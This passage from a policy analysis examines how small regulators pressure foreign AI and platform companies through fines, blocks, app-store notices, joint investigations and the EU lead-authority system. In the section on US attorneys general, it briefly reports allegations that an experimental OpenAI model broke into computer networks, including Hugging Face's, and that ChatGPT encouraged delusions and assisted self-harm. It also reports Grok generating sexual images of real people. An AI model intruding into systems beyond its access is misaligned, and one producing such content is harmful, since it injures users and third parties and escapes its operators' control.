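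It is hard to tell how many customers this has put off. Clearview says it has none in the EU, but it was already saying so in May 2021, before any of the fines against it. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom suspects the police still use the service but has no hard evidence. Data published by BuzzFeed linked the Dutch police to between 51 and 100 searches by early 2020. The minister responsible said in 2021 that an individual officer might have tried the service, but that the police did not use it in their work.

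The fines may also have kept Clearview out of the European market. Biometric Update's *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion* reports that the company told Italian investigators it had been testing its product to support a rollout. That rollout never fully happened, and by 2025 people in the EU could apparently reach the service only through a VPN. The timing suggests that the investigations and bad publicity mattered more than the fines, as they probably did when Clearview left Canada. But the fines give it a good reason not to return, because if it opened an office in Athens, Greece would have assets to seize.

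However, excluding Clearview from the European market does not remove Europeans from its database. The company can still sell searches of a Greek woman's photographs to American police even if it earns nothing in Greece, so most of the harm to her remains.

Pursuing executives is more promising than pursuing the company's money, because executives may want to visit Europe. The Dutch regulator has investigated whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable and whether they could be arrested on entering the EU. It said it would ask for new laws if existing ones did not allow this. A director might take even a small chance of arrest seriously, since the director would go to prison while the company kept the profit. So far, no Clearview executive is known to have paid a fine or been arrested in Europe, and the threat will weaken if prosecutors leave the Austrian complaint unanswered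 for years.

Unpaid fines can also do damage by leading other companies to conclude that *k* is low. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that Clearview's chief legal officer publicly called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". Solomon describes PimEyes, a face search service that is open to the public and believed to be registered in Belize. Privacy experts say PimEyes also claims to be beyond the reach of EU enforcement. It stayed open despite nearly €100 million in fines on Clearview.

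## Blocking, market exit and trade pressure

A regulator that can't collect a fine from a company may still be able to give orders to intermediaries, the third parties through which the company reaches its users. Internet providers, app stores, payment firms and business customers often have staff and money in the regulator's territory, so an order to them doesn't depend on a foreign court or the company's cooperation.

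Internet providers can block a website in two main ways. The simpler way is to stop looking up the numerical address of the site's server when a user types the site's name, but users can get around this with a different lookup service or a VPN. The provider can instead refuse to carry any traffic to that address, which is harder to evade but can cut off unrelated sites that share the address.

An app store can remove an app in one country. This stops new downloads, but the app usually keeps working on phones that already have it, and the website stays open. A payment firm can refuse to process subscriptions, but this doesn't affect free chatbots. Business customers are the most exposed to enforcement because a regulator can fine them directly, as the Dutch regulator threatened to do to Clearview's customers.

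### What the market is worth

In section 1, a company obeyed when *c* < *pF* + *qV*. Suppose that the regulator can't collect its fine but is certain to shut the company out, so that *p* is zero and *q* is one. The company then obeys when *c* < *V*. X's fight over one intimate image suggested that the precedent can cost far more than the change itself, so it helps to separate the two. Let *c* be the direct cost of the change and *s* the cost of the precedent, meaning the similar demands that other governments may then make. The company complies when

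*V* > *c* + *s*

and otherwise leaves. Suppose an AI provider looks five years ahead and makes €1 million a year in a small country and €100 million a year in a large one. Ignoring interest, *V* is €5 million in the first and €500 million in the second. The costs below are invented.

| What the regulator demands | *c* (€m) | *s* (€m) | Small market | Large market |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A warning in the local language | 0.05 | 0 | Complies | Complies |
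| A filter that the company already runs elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.3 | Complies | Complies |
| The same filter, built from scratch | 6 | 2 | Leaves | Complies |
| Retraining the model without residents' data | 20 | 100 | Leaves | Complies |
| Worldwide removal of posts that are lawful elsewhere | 0.01 | 800 | Leaves | Leaves |

A small regulator will often do best by asking for something a larger regulator has already made the company build, such as a filter, because this lowers the cost of complying and sets a precedent. But this approach still depends on the company having customers to lose in the small regulator's market. Clearview had agreed to filters for Illinois but refused them for British Columbia, where it no longer had customers.

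The company may also doubt that the regulator will go through with a block. If it puts the chance at one in five, the small market counts for only €1 million in its calculation, which is still enough for the company to make the two cheapest changes.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself; the order didn't require internet providers to block anything. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

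In April the authority published its conditions and a deadline of 30 April (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added an online form for opting out of the use of personal data, a privacy policy that people could read before registering and a notice explaining how it used data for training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied these changes across Europe. Some of the new information also went to people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

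The Italian market was worth very little to OpenAI at the time. When the Garante later fined the company €15 million, OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period under investigation, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). But a form and a privacy notice cost little, and Italy was applying a law that it shares with the rest of the EU. If OpenAI had stayed away, other European regulators might have made the same demands, and it would have had a much larger market to lose. The risk of such a precedent helped the Garante, but a country enforcing a law that no neighbour shares can't count on it.

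The fine achieved much less. The Garante decided on it in November 2024 and announced it that December, along with an order for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in full on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

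The Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under EU data protection rules, a company with its main establishment in one member state deals with that state's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order of March 2023, and Ireland formally recognised it in February 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Garante, Italy's regulator, claimed it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Dublin because Italy had not yet made a final decision. Other European regulators had already sent their files there. Ireland can still pursue the allegations, but there is no public sign that Italy has revived its fine.

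Italy got OpenAI to make the main changes it wanted in four weeks, when it could interrupt the service, but it lost a three-year case over the fine. The suspension was only partly successful, because OpenAI never ran an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. That failure was one of the violations behind the fine.

### What the suspension cost users

ChatGPT disappeared suddenly from Italy but stayed available in neighbouring countries, so economists could compare the two using GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Their replacement for that paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 users and found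 no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before ChatGPT's four-week suspension in Italy until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Over 20 working days, 6.4% would be about 1.3 days of work per programmer, although the study counted code contributions rather than hours.

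The longer study is probably a better guide to the effects of a block lasting weeks, since Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four days on either side of the block they studied. But neither study shows how a block affected other users, such as students or shopkeepers. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and they are better than most people at getting round a block.

Many Italians tried to get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that use of VPNs and encrypted routing rose quickly after the announcement. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs could have distorted their results and concluded that this was unlikely. If nearly every programmer had used one, there would have been little loss to measure. A block that some people evade can therefore still cut off enough users to matter to the company, though those users will tend to be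 the less technical ones.

These drawbacks also weaken the regulator's threat. More people rely on chatbots for work than in 2023, so the company knows that a four-week suspension would annoy more voters.

### One Chinese company and three German and Italian regulators

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, just after the Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the app was gone from the stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could still log in.

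Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, then opened a consumer case in June 2025, arguing that DeepSeek did too little to warn users that its chatbot could produce false information, known as hallucinations. Before the case, DeepSeek displayed only a generic notice that users were dealing with an AI system, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. This time the company negotiated, and in December the AGCM accepted binding commitments from it and closed the case without finding a violation, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026).

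DeepSeek put a permanent warning in Italian below its chat window and promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports a 120-day compliance period before possible fines.

The model explains this contrast well. Both cases involved DeepSeek and the Italian market, but adding a line of Italian text costs almost nothing, whereas the privacy case concerned the legal basis for the whole service and the storage of users' data in China. The commitments also cover the website and app that Italians use, which suggests that the privacy ban had not ended the service in Italy. DeepSeek's warning substantively changes what users know, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

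On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its apps from the German app stores. DeepSeek did neither. Kamp didn't fine the company because she couldn't have enforced a fine in China, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Instead, on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

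The notice relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. Such a notice makes an app store aware of the allegation but doesn't oblige it to remove the app. However, a store that knows it is hosting illegal content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. Kamp was in effect asking Apple and Google to decide whether DeepSeek had broken data protection law.

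Both app stores refused to block the app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, says she would complain through the stores' internal procedures and might then try out-of-court dispute settlement. It still calls the notice a pragmatic approach to serious violations.

Theodore Christakis, a law professor, thinks Kamp chose the wrong tool and may have been wrong about the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that a user who types directly into a foreign company's chatbot isn't making a "transfer" under the European regulators' own guidelines, so the rule Kamp cited may not apply. He would reserve app-store action for uncooperative companies with no base in the EU, and use a binding order under Article 9 of the Act, which a court can review. That also seems a better route for a small regulator, because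 Apple and Google can turn down a request from a city of under four million people without penalty, but ignoring a lawful order would put their German business at risk.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because it was producing sexual images of real people, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines soon followed. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes this as a move "from late adopters to early movers" in regulating AI.

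Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia all restored access to Grok within about three weeks. xAI told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content". Malaysia received promises of additional preventive measures. Indonesia waited until 1 February to lift its block, and did so conditionally in return for a written commitment, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. However, ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had listed Indonesia among the countries with access a week earlier. Indonesian officials said they would keep checking whether the measures worked and might block Grok again (Marketing-Interactive).

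These countries have large populations, but they probably bring xAI little revenue. The demand was fairly easy to meet, because xAI already had to restrict the same feature for others. Britain and California had opened investigations by mid-January, and X announced limits on editing pictures of real people while the first blocks were still in force. The EU opened its own case later that month. The blocks probably helped to secure local promises, but nobody can separate their effect on the product from the larger regulators' effect.

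It is harder to establish whether the harm fell. As with any geoblocked feature, a safer Grok for Filipino users does not protect Filipino women from users abroad, and none of the three governments has published tests of whether xAI kept its promises.

### Brazil and X

Brazil's dispute with X shows how much pressure a government can apply through companies within its reach, although Brazil is a large country and X faced its Supreme Court rather than a regulator. In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading falsehoods and attacking democracy. X refused, and on 17 August it said it was closing its Brazilian office because Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law required X to have a representative in the country. On 30 August, after X had ignored a deadline to name one, Moraes suspended the platform.

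The telecoms regulator told internet providers to block X. Moraes also set a fine of R$50,000 a day, about US$9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. He ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that part of the order within hours. VPNs have many lawful uses, and removing the apps would have hurt people who had never used X.

He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's SpaceX. Starlink said it would not block X for its customers, but blocked it a few days later. The freeze worked because Musk had a second business in Brazil with money and customers, but it made one company liable for another's fines, which courts in many countries would be reluctant to allow.

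On 18 September many Brazilians could use X again because the company had started routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Blocking Cloudflare's addresses would have taken down many of those sites too. X called the return inadvertent. Moraes imposed a further fine of R$5 million a day, Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic, and the block resumed.

X then gave in, naming a legal representative, blocking the accounts and paying R$28.6 million (about US$5 million). The payment first went to the wrong bank, which delayed the platform's return until 8 October, 39 days after the suspension. By then millions of people had joined competitors such as Bluesky, and that loss would have grown if the suspension had lasted longer.

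X said it was defending free speech against illegal orders, so the precedent mattered a great deal to it. It complied because more than 20 million people used X in Brazil. A country of one million people that suspended X would have had far less leverage, and probably no Starlink accounts worth freezing. Suspending a whole platform also silences many people to reach a few accounts, whatever the size of the country. Critics in Brazil thought this was excessive, and the fines for VPN users even more so.

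### Does local deployment give small states power?

Hacker and colleagues, writing on the Oxford law faculty's blog, are optimistic about regulating local deployers because of competition. They expect many small firms to compete because they think building an application on an existing model is much like ordinary software development. Firms that obey the rules have a reason to report competitors that don't. Small firms also can't outbid the regulator for technical staff as easily as a giant company can.

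The argument depends on a competitive market, and Hacker and colleagues advise governments to prevent concentration first. Much of the AI in the cases above reached people without a local deployer. Residents of Italy and Malaysia used ChatGPT and Grok directly, and a regulator with no local firm to approach is left with blocking. As developers sell more finished products, there will be less business for local firms.

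Even where a local deployer exists, it may be unable to fix the fault. A bank can switch off a chatbot that discriminates against some customers, but it can't retrain the model behind it. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't deal with every risk. A strict regulator may also penalise local businesses for a foreign company's mistake, while their competitors across the border keep using the same model.

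Capacity is also a problem. Local firms are easier to fine than a large foreign company, but fining fifty of them takes fifty investigations. A regulator that can finish only one contested case a year would have to rely on firms settling quickly, as small ones probably would.

In many uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans, the decision and the harm both happen locally, so the regulator can order the employer or clinic to stop. Those customers can then press the developer themselves. Governments can do the same as buyers, by refusing to sign a contract for a school or hospital system unless the developer shares its test results. A government that spends €10 million a year on AI services may have more influence as a customer than as a regulator, though only over the version it buys.

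### When the company threatens to leave

Companies sometimes threaten publicly to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. In 2025 Meta suggested that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, and later settled there. A company loses little by making such a threat, so the threat is weak evidence of what it will do.

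Canada provides a better test because two companies faced the same law. Its Online News Act required the largest platforms to pay news publishers. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 and was still doing so two years later. Google also threatened to remove news links, but agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100 million a year. News is a small part of what people do on Facebook, but Google's search engine would be less useful without it.

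Meta could drop news in Canada without leaving the country. The simple model omits this option, in which a company compares *c* + *s* with the value of only the feature it would lose, which may be a tiny part of *V*. The option weakens large regulators too. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU for the time being, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Macs, which the relevant rules don't cover, would get it, according to MacTechNews' *Petition für Siri AI & Apple Intelligence in der EU*.

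*EU-Sprecher* (Marlene, 2026) reported that the EU rejected Apple's explanation for withholding Siri AI in Europe. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Apple couldn't comply or didn't want to. Either way, withholding a feature leads some of the regulator's own public to lobby on the company's side. A petition demanding Siri AI for Europeans soon had about 10,000 signatures.

### Tariffs, visas and Congress

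Companies that don't want to leave can ask their home government for help. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on US chip exports against any country whose digital rules discriminated against American technology.

A tariff changes the regulator's bargaining position. Suppose a small country exports €3 billion of goods a year to the United States and faces an extra 10% tariff. If its exporters absorb half of that, they lose €150 million a year, while the AI provider in the earlier example makes only €1 million a year in the country. The trade minister will question whether one order is worth the risk, and even a legally independent regulator depends on the government for its budget and its statute. This pressure lowers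 *q* in the model.

Canada gave way to this kind of pressure over its digital services tax. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and Canada cancelled it two days later, just before the first payments were due. In July Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, mainly over the prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro, but also over court orders to US social media companies. The US government also revoked Moraes's visa and imposed financial sanctions on him. Brazil did not give way, and its courts convicted Bolsonaro. In November the US exempted coffee, beef and other foods from most of the tariff, and in December it lifted the sanctions on Moraes. American shoppers were paying more for coffee by then, and few small countries sell anything that Americans would miss as much.

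In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers behind these tariffs don't allow a president to impose tariffs. Other trade laws still do, but most require an investigation first, which gives a small country some time to negotiate.

Visa bans are easier for Washington to impose than tariffs, and they target individuals. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor speech in the United States. That December it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and the heads of organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. An official at a small regulator may worry more about a visa ban than a minister does about tariffs, particularly if she has family or future work in the United States.

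In November 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the US House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, to testify before the committee and accused her of threatening Americans' free speech. His main example was her attempt to make X remove the Wakeley stabbing video worldwide, a case she had dropped 17 months earlier. The pressure doesn't seem to have changed eSafety's work. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025 as planned, and X agreed to its A$650,000 penalty in May 2026.

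Other American measures would protect companies from the orders themselves. Since 2010 the SPEECH Act has stopped US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. A bill in Wyoming, the GRANITE Act, would go further by letting people sue foreign governments over censorship orders, though a federal law on sovereign immunity would probably defeat many of these suits. By contrast, in August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned 13 technology companies that they might break US consumer law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government.

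The warning may matter more than the bill. US courts already refuse to collect foreign fines, so the bill would add little protection, and no American statute can protect a company's bank account in São Paulo. But a company that risks a penalty at home for obeying a foreign order has a higher *c*, at least for worldwide orders. That risk also gives it a respectable reason to offer only a geoblock.

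### The charge of discrimination

American critics say that foreign digital rules single out US companies. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, cites several figures to support this claim in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU designated five American companies and only one Chinese service. US companies account for 83% of fines under EU data protection law but only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, the work of 355 people for a year, on complying with the Digital Markets Act. ITIF argues that Chinese competitors are catching up while American engineers work on compliance.

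The complaint about compliance costs is fair, and those costs grow with each new set of rules. The 83% figure is less persuasive. ITIF writes that US companies have "paid" this share of the fines, but Ireland, which imposed the largest ones, has collected very little of the money. Imports are also a poor comparison, because Meta and Google serve Europeans largely through Irish subsidiaries. A better comparison would be the share of Europeans' personal data that American companies hold, which must be far above 10%.

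Regulators answer that they judge companies by size and conduct, and that most of the largest platforms happen to be American. Some of the record supports them. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. In its campaign on hallucinations, the AGCM obtained commitments from a Chinese, a French and a Turkish company, but no American one. American states such as Texas also pursue the large American platforms.

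This doesn't settle the matter, because legislators can write a size threshold that they know only foreign companies will meet. For example, Canada's digital services tax fell mostly on American firms. It is more informative to compare a foreign company with a local one that does the same thing. A small regulator can prepare for the accusation by pursuing some local firms under the same rule and publishing how it chooses its cases. This requires few resources and would also help its order survive a challenge in court.

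## Regulator networks and joint cases

Small regulators that cannot move a company alone often work together. What they gain depends on what they share.

| What they share | Example | What each regulator still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Global Online Safety Regulators Network | The whole case |
| Staff and experts | The Support Pool of Experts for Europe's privacy regulators | Makes the order and defends it |
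| Investigations | US state attorneys general | Sues under its own state's law |
| Legal effect | Europe's lead-authority system for data protection | Comments on another regulator's draft |

Regulators can make a case cheaper or better by sharing information, experts or investigations, but each regulator's order still applies only in its own jurisdiction unless other jurisdictions also give it legal effect.

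### Information

Australia, Fiji and the UK founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in November 2022, with support from Ireland, according to Ofcom's *Regulators collaborate through new global network to counter online harm*. The network now has nine members. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists working groups on supervision and risk assessment, a quarterly newsletter and discussions on subjects such as deepfakes, but reports no joint investigation or order.

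The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Regulatory Index* (2025) compares members' laws, so a regulator can see which other members could make the same demand of a company. The network has also issued a joint statement setting out common principles for checking users' ages. Digital Policy Alert's *Global Online Safety Regulators Network adopted position statement on age assurance* dates the statement to 22 January 2026. Neither document is legally binding on companies.

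Fiji shows how little this changes for a very small member. The annual budget of its Online Safety Commission was cut from about F$1.5 million to F$1.1 million, according to FBC News' *Online harms getting more serious* (2026). The commission received 1,609 complaints last year, 65% of them involving Meta's platforms, mainly Facebook and Instagram. The new budget comes to about F$680 per complaint. The commissioner, Filipe Batiwale, said that digital evidence can disappear quickly, and the commission wants global companies to respond better when the evidence is abroad. Almost four years of membership has apparently not solved that problem. The network could still save the commission some work, for example if it reused eSafety's questions to AI companion companies.

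UNESCO launched a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities in Bangkok in June 2025 (Media Rights Agenda, *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*). The network was still recruiting in March 2026. SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026) describes a session in Libreville that introduced Gabon's authorities to its mission and structure. There is no public sign yet that the network has helped a member bring a case.

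European privacy regulators exchange more sensitive information. According to Mondaq, their ChatGPT taskforce now covers generative AI in general, and members use it to share details of their investigations and coordinate their public statements. That could stop two regulators from asking a company the same question or giving it contradictory instructions.

### Experts

The taskforce belongs to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which also runs a Support Pool of Experts, a list of outside specialists it can hire for projects that help national regulators. By the end of 2025, the pool had 635 experts and had launched 30 projects, according to the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026). Only 160 of the experts were purely technical, and 453 were lawyers.

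Several projects concern AI. Germany's federal regulator wanted to get better at investigating AI systems, so Kris Shrishak wrote one report on tools for detecting bias and another on how to correct or erase personal data in such systems. The second report is relevant to applying a deletion order like British Columbia's to a trained model. Isabel Barberá wrote a guide to privacy risks in large language models after Croatia's regulator received a growing number of questions from companies. In October 2025 about 50 staff from 24 authorities spent two days in Brussels exchanging methods for auditing AI.

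In another project, the Dutch regulator, which had trouble making companies outside the EU pay fines, asked what US law would let it do in a particular case. Helena Kastlová finished her report in April 2024, according to the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2024* (2025). The Dutch regulator fined Clearview the following month, and Clearview still hasn't paid. The Board does not name the company in the project, but the timing makes Clearview a likely candidate.

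The EDPB's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2025) allows experts to gather evidence and take part in inspections under a regulator's direction, which would help an office with one engineer. But the EDPB's *Support Pool of Experts (SPE) Programme* reports 22 projects and describes only one as dedicated to helping an individual authority. Most of the published results are guides, training courses and software. Only nine authorities have proposed a project since 2022, so a regulator may need some spare capacity even to ask for help.

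The pool also pays little, which limits whom it can attract. An expert earns at most €450 a day plus travel, or about €97,000 for 215 working days. The European Commission's draft budget, *Proyecto Presupuesto anual de la Unión para el ejercicio 2026* (2025), gives the Board €475,500 for outside consultants and studies, with no separate figure for the pool. If the whole amount went to the pool and none went to travel, it would cover 1,056 days at the maximum rate, or about five people working for a year to serve some thirty countries.

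### Investigations

When US state attorneys general work together, a few offices can draft the demand for documents and divide up the work of reading them. Each state then sues under its own consumer law, but these laws are similar enough that the same evidence of deception is useful in most states.

In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). New York and California led the investigation. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's subpoena covered advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, health data, children and older people, and the internal policies for its models. A small state would struggle to review the answers on all these subjects alone.

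On 14 October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The suit is seven weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether eight states can change more at OpenAI than one could.

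Florida had sued alone four and a half months earlier, on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, 2026). A state that large has the resources to sue first, while a smaller one can copy another state's complaint. Kentucky has sued an AI chatbot company, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls its complaint a template that other states can adapt to their own laws. Copying a public complaint requires no network or meetings, but it doesn't provide the evidence.

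An older case suggests how much a state can gain by joining. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over location tracking, an average of just under $10 million each. Texas sued separately and got $1.375 billion, though that also covered other privacy claims. Texas probably did much better alone, but $10 million is a good return for a state that contributed a few weeks of a lawyer's time and would never have sued Google by itself.

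Attorneys general also write joint letters, which cost even less. In January 2026, 35 of them told xAI to do more to stop Grok from producing nonconsensual sexual images. Later that year, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they alleged that an experimental OpenAI model had broken into several computer networks, including one belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Signing such a letter doesn't commit a state to a lawsuit, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many states would pay for one.

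When Character.AI went bankrupt, 42 state attorneys general jointly objected in court to the sale of users' conversations along with the business (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for accounts and data belonging to under-18s.

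Under those terms, the attorneys general have not stopped the transfer of adults' data. They may not deserve credit for protecting the children's data either. Character.AI had already restricted chats for under-18s, and a buyer has little reason to want records that could involve it in lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

In Europe, 32 privacy regulators ran a joint inquiry in 2025 into how organisations handle requests to erase personal data. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that 764 organisations replied. The inquiry led to a report with non-binding recommendations. A small regulator can learn from such an inquiry which failures are common, but it must still make and defend any order itself, as the Canadian provinces found after investigating Clearview together.

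### Legal effect and the lead authority

EU data protection law goes further by letting one regulator's decision bind a company in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA consists of the 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Cross-border cases take four steps.

1. The regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters becomes the lead authority and investigates.
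2. It sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object.
3. If they can't settle an objection among themselves, the Board votes, and the lead authority must follow the result.
4. The lead authority issues the final decision, which applies across the EEA.

The model lets a company deal with one regulator instead of 30, and people in Malta benefit from investigations that Malta could never have afforded. In 2025 regulators in the system opened 414 cross-border cases and issued 572 final decisions, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2026). The decisions vary enormously in importance. One set of decisions, which an expert summarised for the Board, ranged from a case about hairdressers who demanded a phone number for a walk-in haircut to one about advertising that affected nearly everyone in Europe.

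Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn, X and OpenAI all have their European headquarters in Ireland. The regulator of a country of just over five million people therefore leads most of the cases that matter to AI and platform companies, and any delay there holds up everyone else involved.

### Norway's ban on Meta

Norway has about as many people as Ireland, isn't in the EU and has no vote on the European Data Protection Board. In 2023 its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, still used an emergency procedure to get a ban on Meta that covered the whole EEA.

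The dispute began in May 2018, when noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram tracked people for advertising without valid consent. Meta argued that users had agreed to the tracking by accepting its terms of service, and that it needed the data to fulfil this contract. The Irish regulator accepted this argument in its draft decision. Other regulators objected, and the Board overruled Ireland. In January 2023 the Irish regulator announced fines of €390 million and gave Meta three months to comply. Meta then stopped relying on the contract and claimed a "legitimate interest" in most of the same tracking, a legal basis that also didn't require consent.

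| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | The EU's top court, in a German case, rejects Meta's main arguments for tracking without consent |
| 14 July | Norway bans the tracking of its residents for advertising without consent, for three months from 4 August |
| 1 August | Meta says it intends to ask European users for consent, but gives no date |
| 14 August | Norway starts charging NOK 1 million a day |
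| 6 September | An Oslo court refuses Meta's request to suspend the ban |
| Late September | Norway asks the Board to make the ban permanent and extend it to the EEA |
| 27 October | The Board tells Ireland to impose the wider ban within two weeks |
| 30 October | Meta announces a paid version without advertisements |
| 10 November | Ireland adopts the ban |

Norway would normally have had to wait for Ireland's regulator to act. But when people's rights need urgent protection, any regulator concerned can impose measures in its own country for up to three months, then ask the Board for a binding decision. Through this procedure, the ban expanded from a country of 5.5 million people to an area of about 450 million in under four months.

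The daily fine of NOK 1 million, or about €87,000, was trivial for Meta, which took in that much revenue in less than half a minute. The fines ran for 82 days, until Norway's ban was due to expire on 3 November, so they could have reached at most NOK 82 million, or about €7 million. They kept the dispute active while Norway waited for the Board, but the threat to Meta's European business, which brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue, must have mattered far more.

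Norway can't take all the credit for Meta's August promise, which Meta attributed to the Irish regulator's changing interpretation of the law after recent court rulings. Meta also complained in November that regulators had known of its plan for weeks. Still, the promise came less than three weeks after Norway's order, and the ban left Meta little room to delay.

The change in tracking was also smaller than the ban suggests. European users had to either pay €9.99 a month on the web or consent to the same kind of advertising. This gave Meta a new legal basis but changed its conduct little, so it was closer to formal than substantive compliance. In April 2024 the Board said that large platforms would mostly not get valid consent from such a choice. That November Meta cut the price and offered a free version with less personalised advertising. The European Commission later fined Meta €200 million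 under the Digital Markets Act over the original choice.

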